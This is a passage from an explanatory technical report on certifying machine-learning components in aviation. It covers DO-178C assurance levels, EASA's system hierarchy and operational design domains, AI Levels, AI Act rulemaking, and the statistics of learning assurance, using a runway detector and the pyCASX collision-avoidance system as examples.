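This makes level D a real route to approval, but approval depends on the written requirements. Since nobody can define a runway completely, the developers would probably write a performance requirement, such as detecting at least 95% of runways within three kilometres in daylight. Testers can verify this, and a detector that finds the runway in 960 out of 1,000 test images passes. But the 40 failures might all be images with a low sun straight ahead, in which case the detector would fail at the same airport every clear evening. A pilot would want to know that, but the requirement doesn't cover it.

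The Abstraction Layer may also be stricter than DO-178C here. Even at level D, software developers must write requirements for functions that were not in the system requirements, and EASA and the FAA define such functions to include those that appear during the item's development. Read literally, this includes whatever the detector learned in training, such as a response to approach lights. Dmitriev and colleagues avoid the problem under DO-178C by putting everything that training adds in the low-level requirements.

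The effects of a failure determine a system's level, so a manufacturer cannot simply choose level D. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues describe three versions of the sign-reading system, all of which could use an identical network. The first shows the pilot which signs it has recognised, and is level D because the pilot is still looking out of the window. The second can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission, and is level C. The third would help the aircraft to taxi by itself, which makes it level B or A.

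### Two networks at level C

For the level C version, the team used two networks and a conventional monitor. The networks had different architectures, and different people developed them in different programming languages. The team trained one on images from the flight simulator FlightGear and the other on images from X-Plane. Each network draws a box around the sign and names its type. The monitor marks the output as invalid if the types differ or the boxes overlap too little. The team argues that each network then needs only level D assurance.

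The team counted 23 objectives that level C adds to level D, leaving out areas such as planning and source code. It met 14 of them directly and four by testing the trained network rather than the final program. It justified the other five by the architecture. Four of those five closely match what the runway detector fails in the Abstraction Layer: identifying the requirements that training added, tracing low-level requirements, covering those requirements with tests, and covering the code. The fifth is an analysis of how parts of the program exchange data and control. The paper's detailed table relies on ordinary methods for this analysis, but the team did not carry them out.

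Because neither network's weights are traceable, the argument for adding a second network relies on the claim that the two are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. That claim needs evidence that the networks are independent. Both sets of images come from simulators and follow the same list of conditions, which doesn't include night. If signs look different under floodlights, both networks may be wrong together. The team also set the minimum overlap at 0.32 so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time, rather than deriving it from the rate of dangerous errors that level C would allow.

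In an August 2026 review of the field, Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown learned components to be compatible with conventional development assurance up to level C for selected applications. They consider standard verification methods insufficient above level C.

### The white paper's eight properties

In 2021, Delseny and colleagues expected that anyone applying the Abstraction Layer to machine learning might have to supplement it. Their workgroup, which included engineers from aviation, railways and the car industry, first identified eight properties that a learned component should have before certification. Its members considered these properties necessary but not sufficient. The table compares the eight properties with the results for the runway detector.

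| Property | Meaning | Nearest criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Independent people can examine how developers built and verified the system. | PROCESS ASSURANCE | Met |
| Maintainability | Developers can improve the system without breaking requirements that have not changed. | CHANGE MANAGEMENT | Met, with full retesting |
| Specifiability | People can describe the system correctly and completely in requirements. | SPECIFY REQUIREMENTS | Failed |
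| Verifiability | People can determine whether the system meets its requirements. | VERIFY REQUIREMENTS | Met only in form |
| Robustness | The system copes with abnormal inputs and responds alike to similar ones. | VERIFY REQUIREMENTS, in part | Met only in form |
| Resilience | The system continues to operate after a fault. | SPECIFY DESIGN, in part | Mainly a matter for the whole system |
| Data quality | The data are free of defects and have the desired features. | None for training data | Not assessed |
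| Explainability | People can understand the model's behaviour. | None | Not assessed |

The last two rows support the prediction. The Abstraction Layer has no criterion for explainability because ordinary software doesn't need one. Vidot and colleagues explain that the requirements and traces already account for every line of code. The standards the task force worked from had no equivalent of training data.

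The workgroup then identified seven main challenges for certification. Six correspond to properties in the table, and the seventh is the difficulty of combining the statistics of machine learning with failure rates such as one in a billion per flight hour. The other two properties, auditability and maintainability, did not become main challenges. They are also the two for which the criteria work as written, so the workgroup reached much the same division by a different method.

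It also looked for precedents among the opaque components that aviation already accepts. Commercial processors are so complex that engineers treat them partly as black boxes. Engineers rely on the processors' long and widespread service, falling number of known faults, and precisely defined instruction set. A new runway detector has no service record, and its inputs are far less predictable than a processor's instructions.

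Another option is to choose a more transparent model. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions, which the white paper says can serve as low-level requirements after training. Programmers could write code from them, and structural coverage would again be a meaningful measure. This could work well for a component that monitors a few engine temperatures. For the runway detector, the questions would be about the brightness of individual pixels, and a reviewer could follow every one without learning whether the tree recognises runways.

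Supplementing the criteria would therefore not be enough for an image-recognition network. New criteria for data quality and explainability would fill two gaps, but the network would still fail the four existing criteria at levels A to C. The regulators would have to decide what evidence they could accept in place of those four.

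## How EASA divides an AI-based system into levels

All four criteria that the runway detector failed concern the gap between written requirements and trained weights. Engineers can develop the camera, the cockpit display and the code that multiplies and adds under the existing standards, because these parts don't have that gap. EASA's guidance on AI therefore divides a system into levels and confines the new methods to the part that needs them.

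The main text is a 283-page concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which EASA published as Issue 02 in March 2024. It divides an AI-based system into subsystems, at least one of which contains an AI/ML constituent. The constituent is a bounded group of software and hardware items, including at least one that contains a trained model. The other items are conventional, such as a program that prepares the model's input.

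### From the whole system to the trained model

The table applies the hierarchy to an invented landing aid that uses the runway detector to warn the pilot when the aircraft is low and no runway is in view. The fourth column shows a typical division of work between teams. EASA doesn't require this division, because it addresses its objectives to the applicant as a whole.

| Level | Part of the landing aid | What engineers specify | Who verifies it | Claim they can make |
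|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-based system | The camera, the detector, an altimeter, and the warning logic and display | The users and their tasks, the operating conditions and the safety requirements | System and safety engineers | The landing aid is acceptably safe when pilots use it in the stated conditions. |
| Subsystem | The camera and the detector | The functions and requirements allocated to this part | System engineers | The warning logic receives runway information that is accurate and timely enough. |
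| AI/ML constituent | The image-preparation program, the network and the final threshold | The required performance, the operational design domain (ODD) and the constituent's architecture | Machine-learning engineers, with subject experts who review the ODD | The detector performs as required throughout its ODD. |
| Learned model | The 24 units and their 98,000 weights | The model's architecture and the measures of its performance | Machine-learning engineers, using data kept out of training | The model reaches the required performance on data that represent the ODD. |
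| Conventional items | The image-preparation program and the processor | Ordinary software and hardware requirements | Software and hardware testers | Each item does what its requirements state. |

Existing standards cover the top and bottom of the table. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* compares the new layer in between to the one aviation already has for shared computing platforms. The paper is by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins Aerospace.

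In the extra layer, machine-learning engineers turn a performance requirement, such as finding 95% of runways, into something a programmer can use. They train the network and hand it over to serve as low-level requirements, as in the approach of Dmitriev and colleagues.

The trained network may still change when it is installed on the aircraft. Suppose the training computer stores each weight to seven significant digits, but the aircraft's processor keeps only two. The image-preparation program also rounds the brightness of each pixel. Testers could confirm that both programs meet their requirements, even though the combined rounding pushes some real runways below the detection threshold. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, nobody can verify that the installed model still matches the trained one at the level of individual items. Engineers have to check this after combining the items.

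The codes of EASA's objectives follow roughly the same order. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lists several of them. Under objective CO-06, the applicant breaks the system's functions down to the lowest level and allocates each one to a part of the system. Under DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the constituent's ODD and traces them to the conditions for the whole system. Under LM-01, the applicant describes the model's architecture. The applicant must also label every component, function and item as AI-based or not. These labels show where learning assurance, EASA's counterpart to development assurance for learned components, has to begin.

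A learned component does not get a lower development assurance level just because it is a small part of a large system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects the full rigour of whatever level the component is assigned, and that it will not at first accept constituents that contain any item at level A or B. If the safety assessment made the detector software level B, the manufacturer could not use a network for it. It is less clear whether EASA would accept level D for each network in the level C sign reader, since the argument for level D relied on redundancy, not on the size of the part.

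### Operating conditions for the system and for the constituent

Carmakers use "operational design domain" (ODD) for the conditions in which a whole vehicle can drive itself. EASA uses ODD only for the constituent and calls the conditions for a whole system its operational domain (OD).

The distinction is useful because a constituent gets information about the world only through its inputs. The landing aid's OD might include landings at dawn in light rain. The detector receives pixels, so its ODD also has to cover blurred edges, drops of water on the lens and glare from a low sun. If the developers copied the OD without adding these effects, they could collect thousands of images from rainy mornings without getting any that show water on the lens.

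An ODD must also describe how each parameter's values are distributed, because measured performance depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose the detector is right in 99% of clear images and 80% of hazy ones. If 90% of the test images are clear and the rest are hazy, the detector scores 97.1%. At an airport where half of all approaches are hazy, the same detector would be right 89.5% of the time, even though every image is within the permitted range.

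Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried out the refinement from OD to ODD on pyCASX, a Python research system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. PyCASX is modeled on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems whose tables of advice are hard to fit into certified avionics. Its networks are compressed copies of such tables, as were the networks that Christensen and colleagues tested.

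The system has two AI/ML constituents. VCAS advises the pilot to climb or descend, and HCAS advises a turn. The other four parts are conventional. One receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and another calculates how close they will come. A third chooses between advisories when several aircraft are nearby, and the fourth shows and announces the advisory.

The team began by describing the system's users and some typical encounters. From these it wrote an OD with 37 entries, which covers aeroplanes in class C airspace between 10,000 and 66,000 feet and excludes adverse weather. It then divided the system into functions and went through the OD again for each constituent, deciding which entries mattered there. These are some of the results for VCAS:

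| OD of pyCASX | ODD of VCAS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude from 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Altitude difference of up to 10,000 feet, above or below | Vertical advice depends on the difference between the aircraft, not on their height above the sea. |
| Any latitude and longitude | Left out | The advice is the same everywhere. |
| No terrain or structures | Left out | A separate system warns of terrain. |
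| Instrument or visual flight rules | Kept | The rules affect how aircraft behave, and so which encounters the data should contain. |
| Vertical speed of up to 5,000 feet per minute | Kept | VCAS needs it to choose an advisory. |
| Positions from GPS | GPS error added, with a value of none | Sensor errors would change the input. |
| A pilot, on board or remote | Pilot reaction time added, with a value of zero seconds | A delay changes how early the advice must come. |

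The limit of 10,000 feet follows from the maximum vertical speed and the maximum warning time. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute while the other descends at the same rate, they approach each other at 10,000 feet per minute, and VCAS covers at most the next 60 seconds. Two aircraft at 12,000 and 40,000 feet are therefore within the system's OD but outside the ODD of VCAS. This is harmless because they cannot meet within a minute, but a conventional part of pyCASX should detect such pairs and not pass them to the network.

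HCAS needs its own ODD because its developers train it on different data. The table for this ODD omits the vertical speeds and adds angles, horizontal speeds and a distance of up to 122,000 feet, or about 20 nautical miles. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at the OD's maximum of 600 knots, would close that distance in one minute.

Refinement usually removes conditions that are irrelevant to a constituent, but the finished ODD can also be wider than the OD, because training on a broader range of data can make a model more accurate and stable. For example, the developers of the runway detector might train the model on images taken from four kilometres away, even though the landing aid uses the detector only within three.

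### What the pyCASX tables leave open

The reaction time of zero seconds is the least realistic entry. Read literally, it excludes every flight with a human pilot. If a pilot took five seconds to respond in the fastest vertical encounter, the two aircraft would come more than 800 feet closer before either changed course. Werner and colleagues chose zero to match earlier research, and they note that a system that allows for the delay can give its advice earlier. A real applicant would have to measure pilots' reaction times and regenerate the training data.

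Each row of the tables gives a separate range, and the OD is supposed to include every combination of the permitted values, so it includes an aeroplane at 60,000 feet with no airspeed. Developers who sampled encounters evenly from these ranges would train the network partly on flights that cannot happen. The team acknowledges that its format cannot make one range depend on another or describe conditions that change over time.

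Werner and colleagues compare their work with a six-parameter ODD for a similar system from MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning in aviation. The MLEAP version does not specify the type of aircraft, so helicopters could enter the data, and it omits the distributions that EASA requires. Both criticisms are fair, but the pyCASX tables do not fully meet the distribution requirement either. They state a distribution only for entries with a single fixed value, because the rest depend on data the developers have yet to collect.

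The MLEAP version also covers encounters up to 101 seconds ahead, compared with 60 seconds for HCAS. The HCAS table has 18 rows, but a longer list of parameters does not always describe a wider domain. As with ADIMA, nobody can show that either list is complete. EASA expects experts to review the parameters for correctness and completeness, so the result will depend on which parameters they think of.

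The team judged that its method fully met eight of the eleven requirements it drew from EASA's objectives and partly met the other three. But pyCASX was a favourable case, because its inputs are a few numbers with physical units and the standards for ACAS X already describe many of the conditions. Werner and colleagues concede that with images, developers may not know which patterns affect the model's output. They suggest trying the method next on a system that relies more on data and has no standard of its own.

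The study also found that EASA's text does not make clear whether developers may define an ODD from data they have already collected or must derive it from the system's requirements. The team assumed that the ODD must come from the requirements. Otherwise, a developer could describe whatever images it already had, call that description an ODD and report that the images covered it completely.

### Where the constituent's boundary falls

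The draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 has nearly the same hierarchy, running from the ML-based system through the ML-based subsystem and ML constituent down to items. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, defines the constituent as one or more models plus the data processing needed to run them. Developers treat this group as a single entity for assurance.

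The draft allows two arrangements. In category 1, the constituent contains items, as in EASA's hierarchy. In category 2, the constituent is part of one item, so a single program can contain both a network and unrelated conventional code.

Category 2 would suit a small function such as Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins replaced a demanding calculation with a compact network and agreed with the FAA on a method for approving it at level D. If such a network is only one component of a larger program, it would make little sense to give it its own group of software and hardware items.

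The network's place in the system affects who has to compare the installed network with the trained one. In the landing aid, engineers can do this when they connect the detector's programs and processor. If the network is inside a larger program, the software team has to do it while integrating that program. Such a project may have no separate constituent team, so a plan that assigns the comparison to "the constituent team" could leave it undone.

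Werner and colleagues call a function AI-based if the item that implements it "contains an AI/ML constituent", which reverses the order in EASA's hierarchy and fits only category 2. Elsewhere, they describe a constituent as including the model and the processing before and after it, which could easily require several items. Anyone who combines evidence from two suppliers needs to know what each put inside the constituent, because one supplier's performance figure might include errors from preparing the images while the other's does not.

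### AI Levels 1 to 3

The "Level 1 application" in the title of EASA's concept paper refers to an AI Level, not a level of this hierarchy. AI Levels rank how people and machines share authority. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes four AI Levels, including a Level 0 for uses with no part in decisions. The last column of the table applies them to a system that reads airport signs.

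| AI Level | Relationship between the system and its user | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions. | A program sorts recorded images of signs after the flight. |
| 1 | The system helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide. | A display shows the pilot which sign is ahead. |
| 2 | The system and a person cooperate or collaborate, and the system takes some decisions or actions under human oversight. | The system brakes before a holding position, and the pilot can override it. |
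| 3 | The system operates with limited or no human intervention in real time. | The aircraft taxis to the runway with nobody supervising each turn. |

EASA divides each of the upper three levels in two, giving Levels 1A to 3B. The names of the levels vary across its documents. Issue 02 calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", while the 2026 paper refers to cooperation or collaboration.

The level depends on the application, so the same network could be used in every row of the table. In the version with a display, the designers need to know whether the pilot will notice a wrong sign. In the version that brakes, they must also decide how the pilot can take over. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

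AI Levels are separate from development assurance levels, although the two rise together across the versions of the sign reader. A network that estimated airspeed for a cockpit display would be a Level 1 application because it would only assist the pilot, but it would need a high development assurance level because a wrong value could lead the crew to stall the aircraft. A controller that adjusts the cabin lights without human approval has much more authority but can do far less harm.

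Documents on AI in aviation therefore contain three different scales, all described as levels:

| Scale | Values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of the system | System, subsystem, constituent, model and items | Which part of the product people are discussing |
| AI Level | 0 to 3 | How much the system does without a person |
| Development assurance level | A to D | How rigorous development must be, given the harm a failure could cause |

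ED-324 adds to the confusion because it also applies to air traffic management, which has its own scales for rigour. The first edition would cover aircraft systems up to level C and ground systems up to the corresponding limits, AL 3 or SWAL 2. It contains no rules on human factors, so a company could satisfy the standard without deciding how a pilot should work with the system.

### EASA's guidance and the AI Act

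None of EASA's texts on AI is a binding rule yet. Issue 02 offers a "first set of usable objectives" but not definitive guidance, and EASA does not guarantee approval to applicants who follow it. Issue 02 covers only machine learning, including deep learning, at AI Levels 1 and 2. EASA can apply the objectives to a particular project through a certification review item, as it would in a pilot project for ISO 26262.

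Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was already doing this for several companies and expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA can also issue a special condition, which adds requirements for a product when existing rules do not cover one of its features. The UK CAA has consulted on one for small aeroplanes. Its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework and states that the current specifications for these aircraft lack adequate provisions on machine learning.

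EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds AI Level 3, in which the user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or knowledge. In early December, EASA still listed the document as a proposed issue. Developers can use it to see what changes EASA is considering, but Issue 02 remains the published version.

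The pressure for binding rules comes from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 108 applies these to aviation indirectly, by amending the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI used as a safety component. An aircraft manufacturer would therefore meet them through EASA's certification system.

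EASA is preparing those rules in a project called RMT.0742. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference, bases the work on Issue 02 and divides it into four parts:

1. Propose a general framework for trustworthy AI in response to the Act.
2. Write acceptable means of compliance and guidance to go with it.
3. Adapt the rules in the areas of aviation that Article 108 names.
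4. Adapt the rules in other areas, such as aerodromes.

The list of rules that may need amendment has 17 entries, from aircraft design to ground handling. Because Issue 02 is the starting point, the division into systems and constituents is likely to influence all of them, including rules for organisations that have never used ARP4754.

EASA published the first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, intended to allow AI to be used in more areas of aviation later. Bailey reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that it covers AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, which correspond to AI Levels 1 and 2.

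According to Unmanned Airspace, the consultation was to last three months, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each area. The second proposal matters more for the landing aid, because the manufacturer has to satisfy the rules on aircraft design. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards such specific requirements. EASA's list of recent work that month included the first proposal but not a second. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show that the current phase, which includes the rulemaking, continues until 2027.

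### The unfinished industry standard

ED-324 is late as well. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 target. EUROCAE's web page for WG-114, the European half of the committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The wording of the draft's title has also changed from "guidelines" to "considerations". A collection of use cases and a report on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

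The delay affects EASA's rulemaking because the agency would like to recognise a finished standard as a way of meeting the new rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's conditions are that the standard must continue to serve both aircraft and air traffic management, cover models and constituents from end to end, and reflect a wide range of industry practice based on real projects and research. The last condition is hard to meet quickly because few companies have taken a learned component through certification.

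The FAA thinks the draft concentrates on how people develop a model and pays too little attention to the model they install. In meetings with industry, it has asked applicants to write requirements for measurable features of the installed model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the range of inputs that the data cover. The two approaches could be compatible, since most of these measurements would belong at the constituent level. But unless the regulators agree on that, a manufacturer that wants to sell the landing aid in both Europe and the United States may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

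## Learning assurance as evidence for the learned component

To get the landing aid approved in Europe, its manufacturer would need evidence about the runway detector that the existing standards do not produce. EASA calls the work of producing this evidence "learning assurance". This work should give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the AI/ML constituent meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The constituent must also generalise, meaning it performs well on new data from the same distribution as its training data. It must also be robust, meaning it maintains that performance in all foreseeable conditions.

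### The EASA and Daedalean studies

Learning assurance grew out of two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and examined the use of neural networks in safety-critical applications, with a camera-based landing guidance system as its example. The team studied how networks generalise and how to account for them in a safety assessment, and outlined a W-shaped development process, which EASA described as part of a first major step in defining learning assurance.

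According to Aviation Today (2021), the first study established that using neural networks in safety-critical avionics is technically feasible. Daedalean had a commercial interest in that finding, which was far short of product approval.

The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that spots other aircraft in camera images. The first team had mostly left aside the computers used to train and run a network, so the second team examined what can go wrong when a model moves from the training computer to the one that runs it. They also surveyed methods of explaining a network's output and of detecting inputs unlike the training data. By the end, the partners had investigated every step of the W-shaped process, but they listed topics for further research. Daedalean then worked with the FAA on a project that included flight tests of its landing system. One aim was to find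 out whether the same process would satisfy the FAA.

### The eight steps of the W

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with one arm going down from requirements to code and the other going up through tests of the parts and then the whole. EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V because developers in effect build a learned component twice, and each version needs its own verification. Training produces a model on a development computer, and implementation produces the version that runs on the aircraft.

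| Step | Error it should catch | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent requirements | Developers train the detector for the wrong task or conditions. | Reviewed requirements for the detector, its ODD and its data |
| Data management | Images are missing, mislabelled or present in both the training and test sets. | Three separate data sets, with records of origin, labelling and coverage |
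| Learning process management | Developers choose an unsuitable model or relax the pass mark after seeing the results. | Recorded choices of model, training settings and acceptable results |
| Training | The model memorises its images or settles on a poor solution. | Training curves and results on the validation set |
| Verification of the trained model | The model works only on familiar images. | Results of tests on performance, stability and robustness |
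| Implementation | Conversion for the aircraft's processor changes the model's behaviour. | An analysis of each conversion, with ordinary software and hardware records |
| Verification of the implemented model | The installed model gives different answers or answers too late. | Repeated tests on the aircraft's hardware |
| Independent checks of data and learning | Gaps remain in the data or the tests. | Confirmation that both cover the ODD and the requirements |

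Engineers then verify the constituent's requirements in the complete system by ordinary methods.

### Requirements and data

Besides the detector's performance, the developers specify how accurate each image and label must be, how to trace an image to its source and how to protect it from corruption. Later decisions can create new requirements, and EASA expects developers to pass these to the safety assessment, as under DO-178C. For example, developers may decide to crop out the top quarter of every image because it usually shows only sky. A safety engineer might notice that the runway appears there when the aircraft's nose is low.

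Developers divide the labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare candidate models, and they keep the test set for verification. For safety-related uses, EASA requires at least that the test set share no data point with the other two. If the camera took ten images a second on each approach and the developers divided the images at random, the sets could meet this condition, but each test image would have a near-duplicate in the training set and the detector would score well by recognising it. EASA's definition of independence also requires some statistical independence, so the developers should put all the images from one approach, or preferably from one airport, in the same set.

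Some data errors are hard to spot because the wrong value looks valid. EASA calls such a value an inlier. For example, if somebody records an image taken 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 kilometres) from the runway as 2.5 kilometres, the entry appears to fall within the detector's three-kilometre range. A novelty is an input that fits every listed parameter but would fall outside the ODD if the list included one more parameter. The second type of green LED that confused ADIMA seems to be an example.

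Developers can check completeness by dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of conditions, and counting the images in each. They can check whether the images represent real operations by using standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of altitude or brightness in the data with the expected one. EASA concedes that this may not be thorough enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* offers a grid for choosing among methods, but the assessment still depends heavily on expert judgement.

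### Training and verifying the model

Before training, the developers record the model's architecture, how they will set its initial weights and what results they will accept. They also state how far they intend to rely on the training software, and qualify it accordingly. EASA requires them to confirm that the model will not keep learning in service, because Issue 02 does not cover systems that do.

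During training, the developers plot the error on the training and validation sets. If the training error keeps falling while the validation error rises, the model is memorising its training images. A more flexible model can fit more complicated patterns, but it varies more with the images it was trained on. Statisticians call this sensitivity "variance" and the error of a model that is too simple "bias". Developers can estimate the variance by training the same kind of model on several different samples.

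The developers use the test set only after training. They measure the model's performance, report it to the safety assessment and test the model against each applicable requirement. If the result is poor, they may collect more images and train again, but EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, because the developers have now used it to improve the model, and they may need a new one. Cima and colleagues admit that the 2020 report was somewhat misleading about this, and explain that the test set is not part of the cycle of training and validation.

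### Moving the model to the aircraft

Engineers next remove the parts of the model used only in training, convert it to a format the aircraft's processor can use and perhaps simplify its arithmetic. They set a tolerance for differences in behaviour between the original and modified models, and check that each change stays within it. Any change that exceeds the tolerance has to go back to the learning steps. Programmers then write the code under DO-178C as usual. Graphics processors are more difficult because tasks running on them can interfere with one another in complex ways, and EASA acknowledges that existing hardware guidance does not cover this.

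Testers then run the test set again on the aircraft's hardware. They should compare the two versions' answers image by image, because versions with equal scores can still disagree on many images. If each is wrong on 300 of 10,000 images, but on different ones, both score 97% and they disagree on 600 images. Testers also measure how long the model takes to answer and repeat the stability and robustness tests. Finally, they test the complete constituent on its processor, and again with the real camera and its other connections.

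The independent checks come last in the diagram, although the work can start earlier. Reviewers confirm that the ODD still looks right, that the data sets meet their requirements and that somebody has justified every discrepancy in the tests. EASA also expects the evaluation to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. The airport sign reader's six parameters have 1,296 combinations of values but only 166 pairs of values, such as one kind of weather with one time of day. Each image covers 15 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them all. Such a set is far more informative than the two photographs that gave the runway detector full code coverage, but it could miss a fault that appears only with a certain combination of weather, time of day and distance.

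### The mathematics of generalisation

The developers want to know the detector's true error rate, the probability that it is wrong about an image from real operations, but they can measure only its error rate on the images they have. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap, and EASA asks applicants for a numerical limit on it.

One approach starts from the training error and allows for the flexibility of the model. EASA gives this example, where N is the number of training images and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails:

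gap < √( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this kind could label in every possible way. If we roughly assume that d equals the number of weights in the detector, 98,000, the developers would need about 350 million training images to limit the gap to five percentage points. With their 20,000 images, the formula gives no useful limit. EASA, drawing on the 2020 study, accepts that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, but allows for tighter ones in future.

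A separate test set gives a much better result. Suppose the model is fixed and the developers test it on n independent images. Each image counts as 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the measured error is an average of n independent values. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that such an average is far from its true value:

P( |measured error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

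Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error at confidence 1 − δ:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 10,000 images and 99% confidence, the margin is √(ln(200)/20,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If the detector is wrong on 3% of the test images, its true error is between about 1.4% and 4.6%. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so the result would be the same for a network a thousand times larger. The developers need four times as many images to halve the margin.

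The result depends on four assumptions:

- **The developers did not use the test images to choose the model.** If they fix 100 candidates in advance and pick the one with the best test score, the margin rises to 2.2 points. If they study the failures and retrain, no simple correction exists.
- **The images are independent.** If the 10,000 images come from 50 approaches, and the detector tends to be right or wrong for a whole approach, the effective sample is closer to 50. The margin for 50 images is 23 points.
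- **The images have the same distribution as real operations.** The earlier detector that scored 97.1% on mostly clear images was right only 89.5% of the time at the hazy airport, a difference several times larger than the margin.
- **The labels are correct.** If 1% of them are wrong, the measured error could be off by up to one more point.

### Rare failures

A margin of 1.6 points is too wide to show that a failure occurs less than once in a thousand trials. Developers can set a tighter bound if they see no failures at all. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this is just under 5%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, they can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A single failure would raise the number of trials they need to about 4,740.

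The number of failure-free trials needed to support a given failure rate is about three divided by that rate. The table applies this rule to the probability limits for large aeroplanes, treating each flight hour as a trial.

| Severity class | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
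| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Three billion hours is the lifetime flying of 50 fleets of 1,000 aircraft, with each aircraft flying 60,000 hours. Any retraining would restart the count, because the claim applies only to the tested model. The trials must also be independent and representative, the probability of failure must stay constant, and every failure must be detected.

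A computer that processed 1,000 simulated images a second would finish three billion in about five weeks, which is practical, but the simulator would also have to produce rare conditions about as often as they occur in the real world. If it omitted a condition that occurs once in ten million flight hours and always makes the detector fail, the simulation could run forever without a failure while the real failure rate was a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures.

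Regulators do not ask for such a demonstration for ordinary software. The limits also apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, and a wrong answer about one image need not cause such a failure if other equipment catches it.

### Stability and robustness

EASA distinguishes the stability of the learning algorithm from that of the trained model. To check the algorithm's stability, developers replace some training images, add labelling errors or start from different random weights, then train again. If ten detectors trained this way had scores ranging from 88% to 97%, a reviewer would suspect that the best score was partly due to luck.

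A trained model is stable if small disturbances in its input, such as camera noise, do not disrupt its output. For the runway detector, engineers can sometimes prove this with simple arithmetic. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and noise changes each pixel by at most 0.01. If the weights of each unit, ignoring minus signs, add up to 50, noise can change that unit's sum by at most 0.5. Replacing negative sums with zero cannot make the change larger. If the 24 final weights, also ignoring minus signs, add up to 2, the total changes by at most 1. An image whose total is 1.4 above the threshold will therefore still count as a runway under any noise within the 0.01 limit. If the total is only 0.3 above the threshold, this calculation cannot establish whether noise could change the result.

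The proof covers one image and its close neighbours. EASA notes that mathematical proofs of robustness are still limited to such local results, yet it expects developers to verify stability over the whole ODD, so in practice they have to rely largely on samples.

Robustness tests use harder cases. An edge case is rare in one ODD parameter, such as very heavy snow, and a corner case is rare in several at once. Testers also try inputs from outside the training distribution and adversarial inputs. In EASA's example of an attack, someone projects images onto a runway so that a landing aid falsely warns the pilot of an object there. Developers can search for adversarial inputs automatically and add them to the training data, although this protects the model mainly against the kinds of attack they looked for.

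### Explainability

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. A pilot using the landing aid may need only a short message that glare is making the detector unreliable, while engineers, regulators and accident investigators need much more information.

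Engineers could examine the runway detector as a whole by displaying the 4,096 weights of each unit as a 64-by-64 picture. They could also examine one answer with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected it. If the map for a motorway at dusk highlighted the rows of lights, they would have found the unintended function that structural coverage missed, but only because they had thought to test an image of a motorway. EASA expects explanations to help show that there is no unintended behaviour, but describes the methods it lists as illustrative, because they apply mainly to networks that process images.

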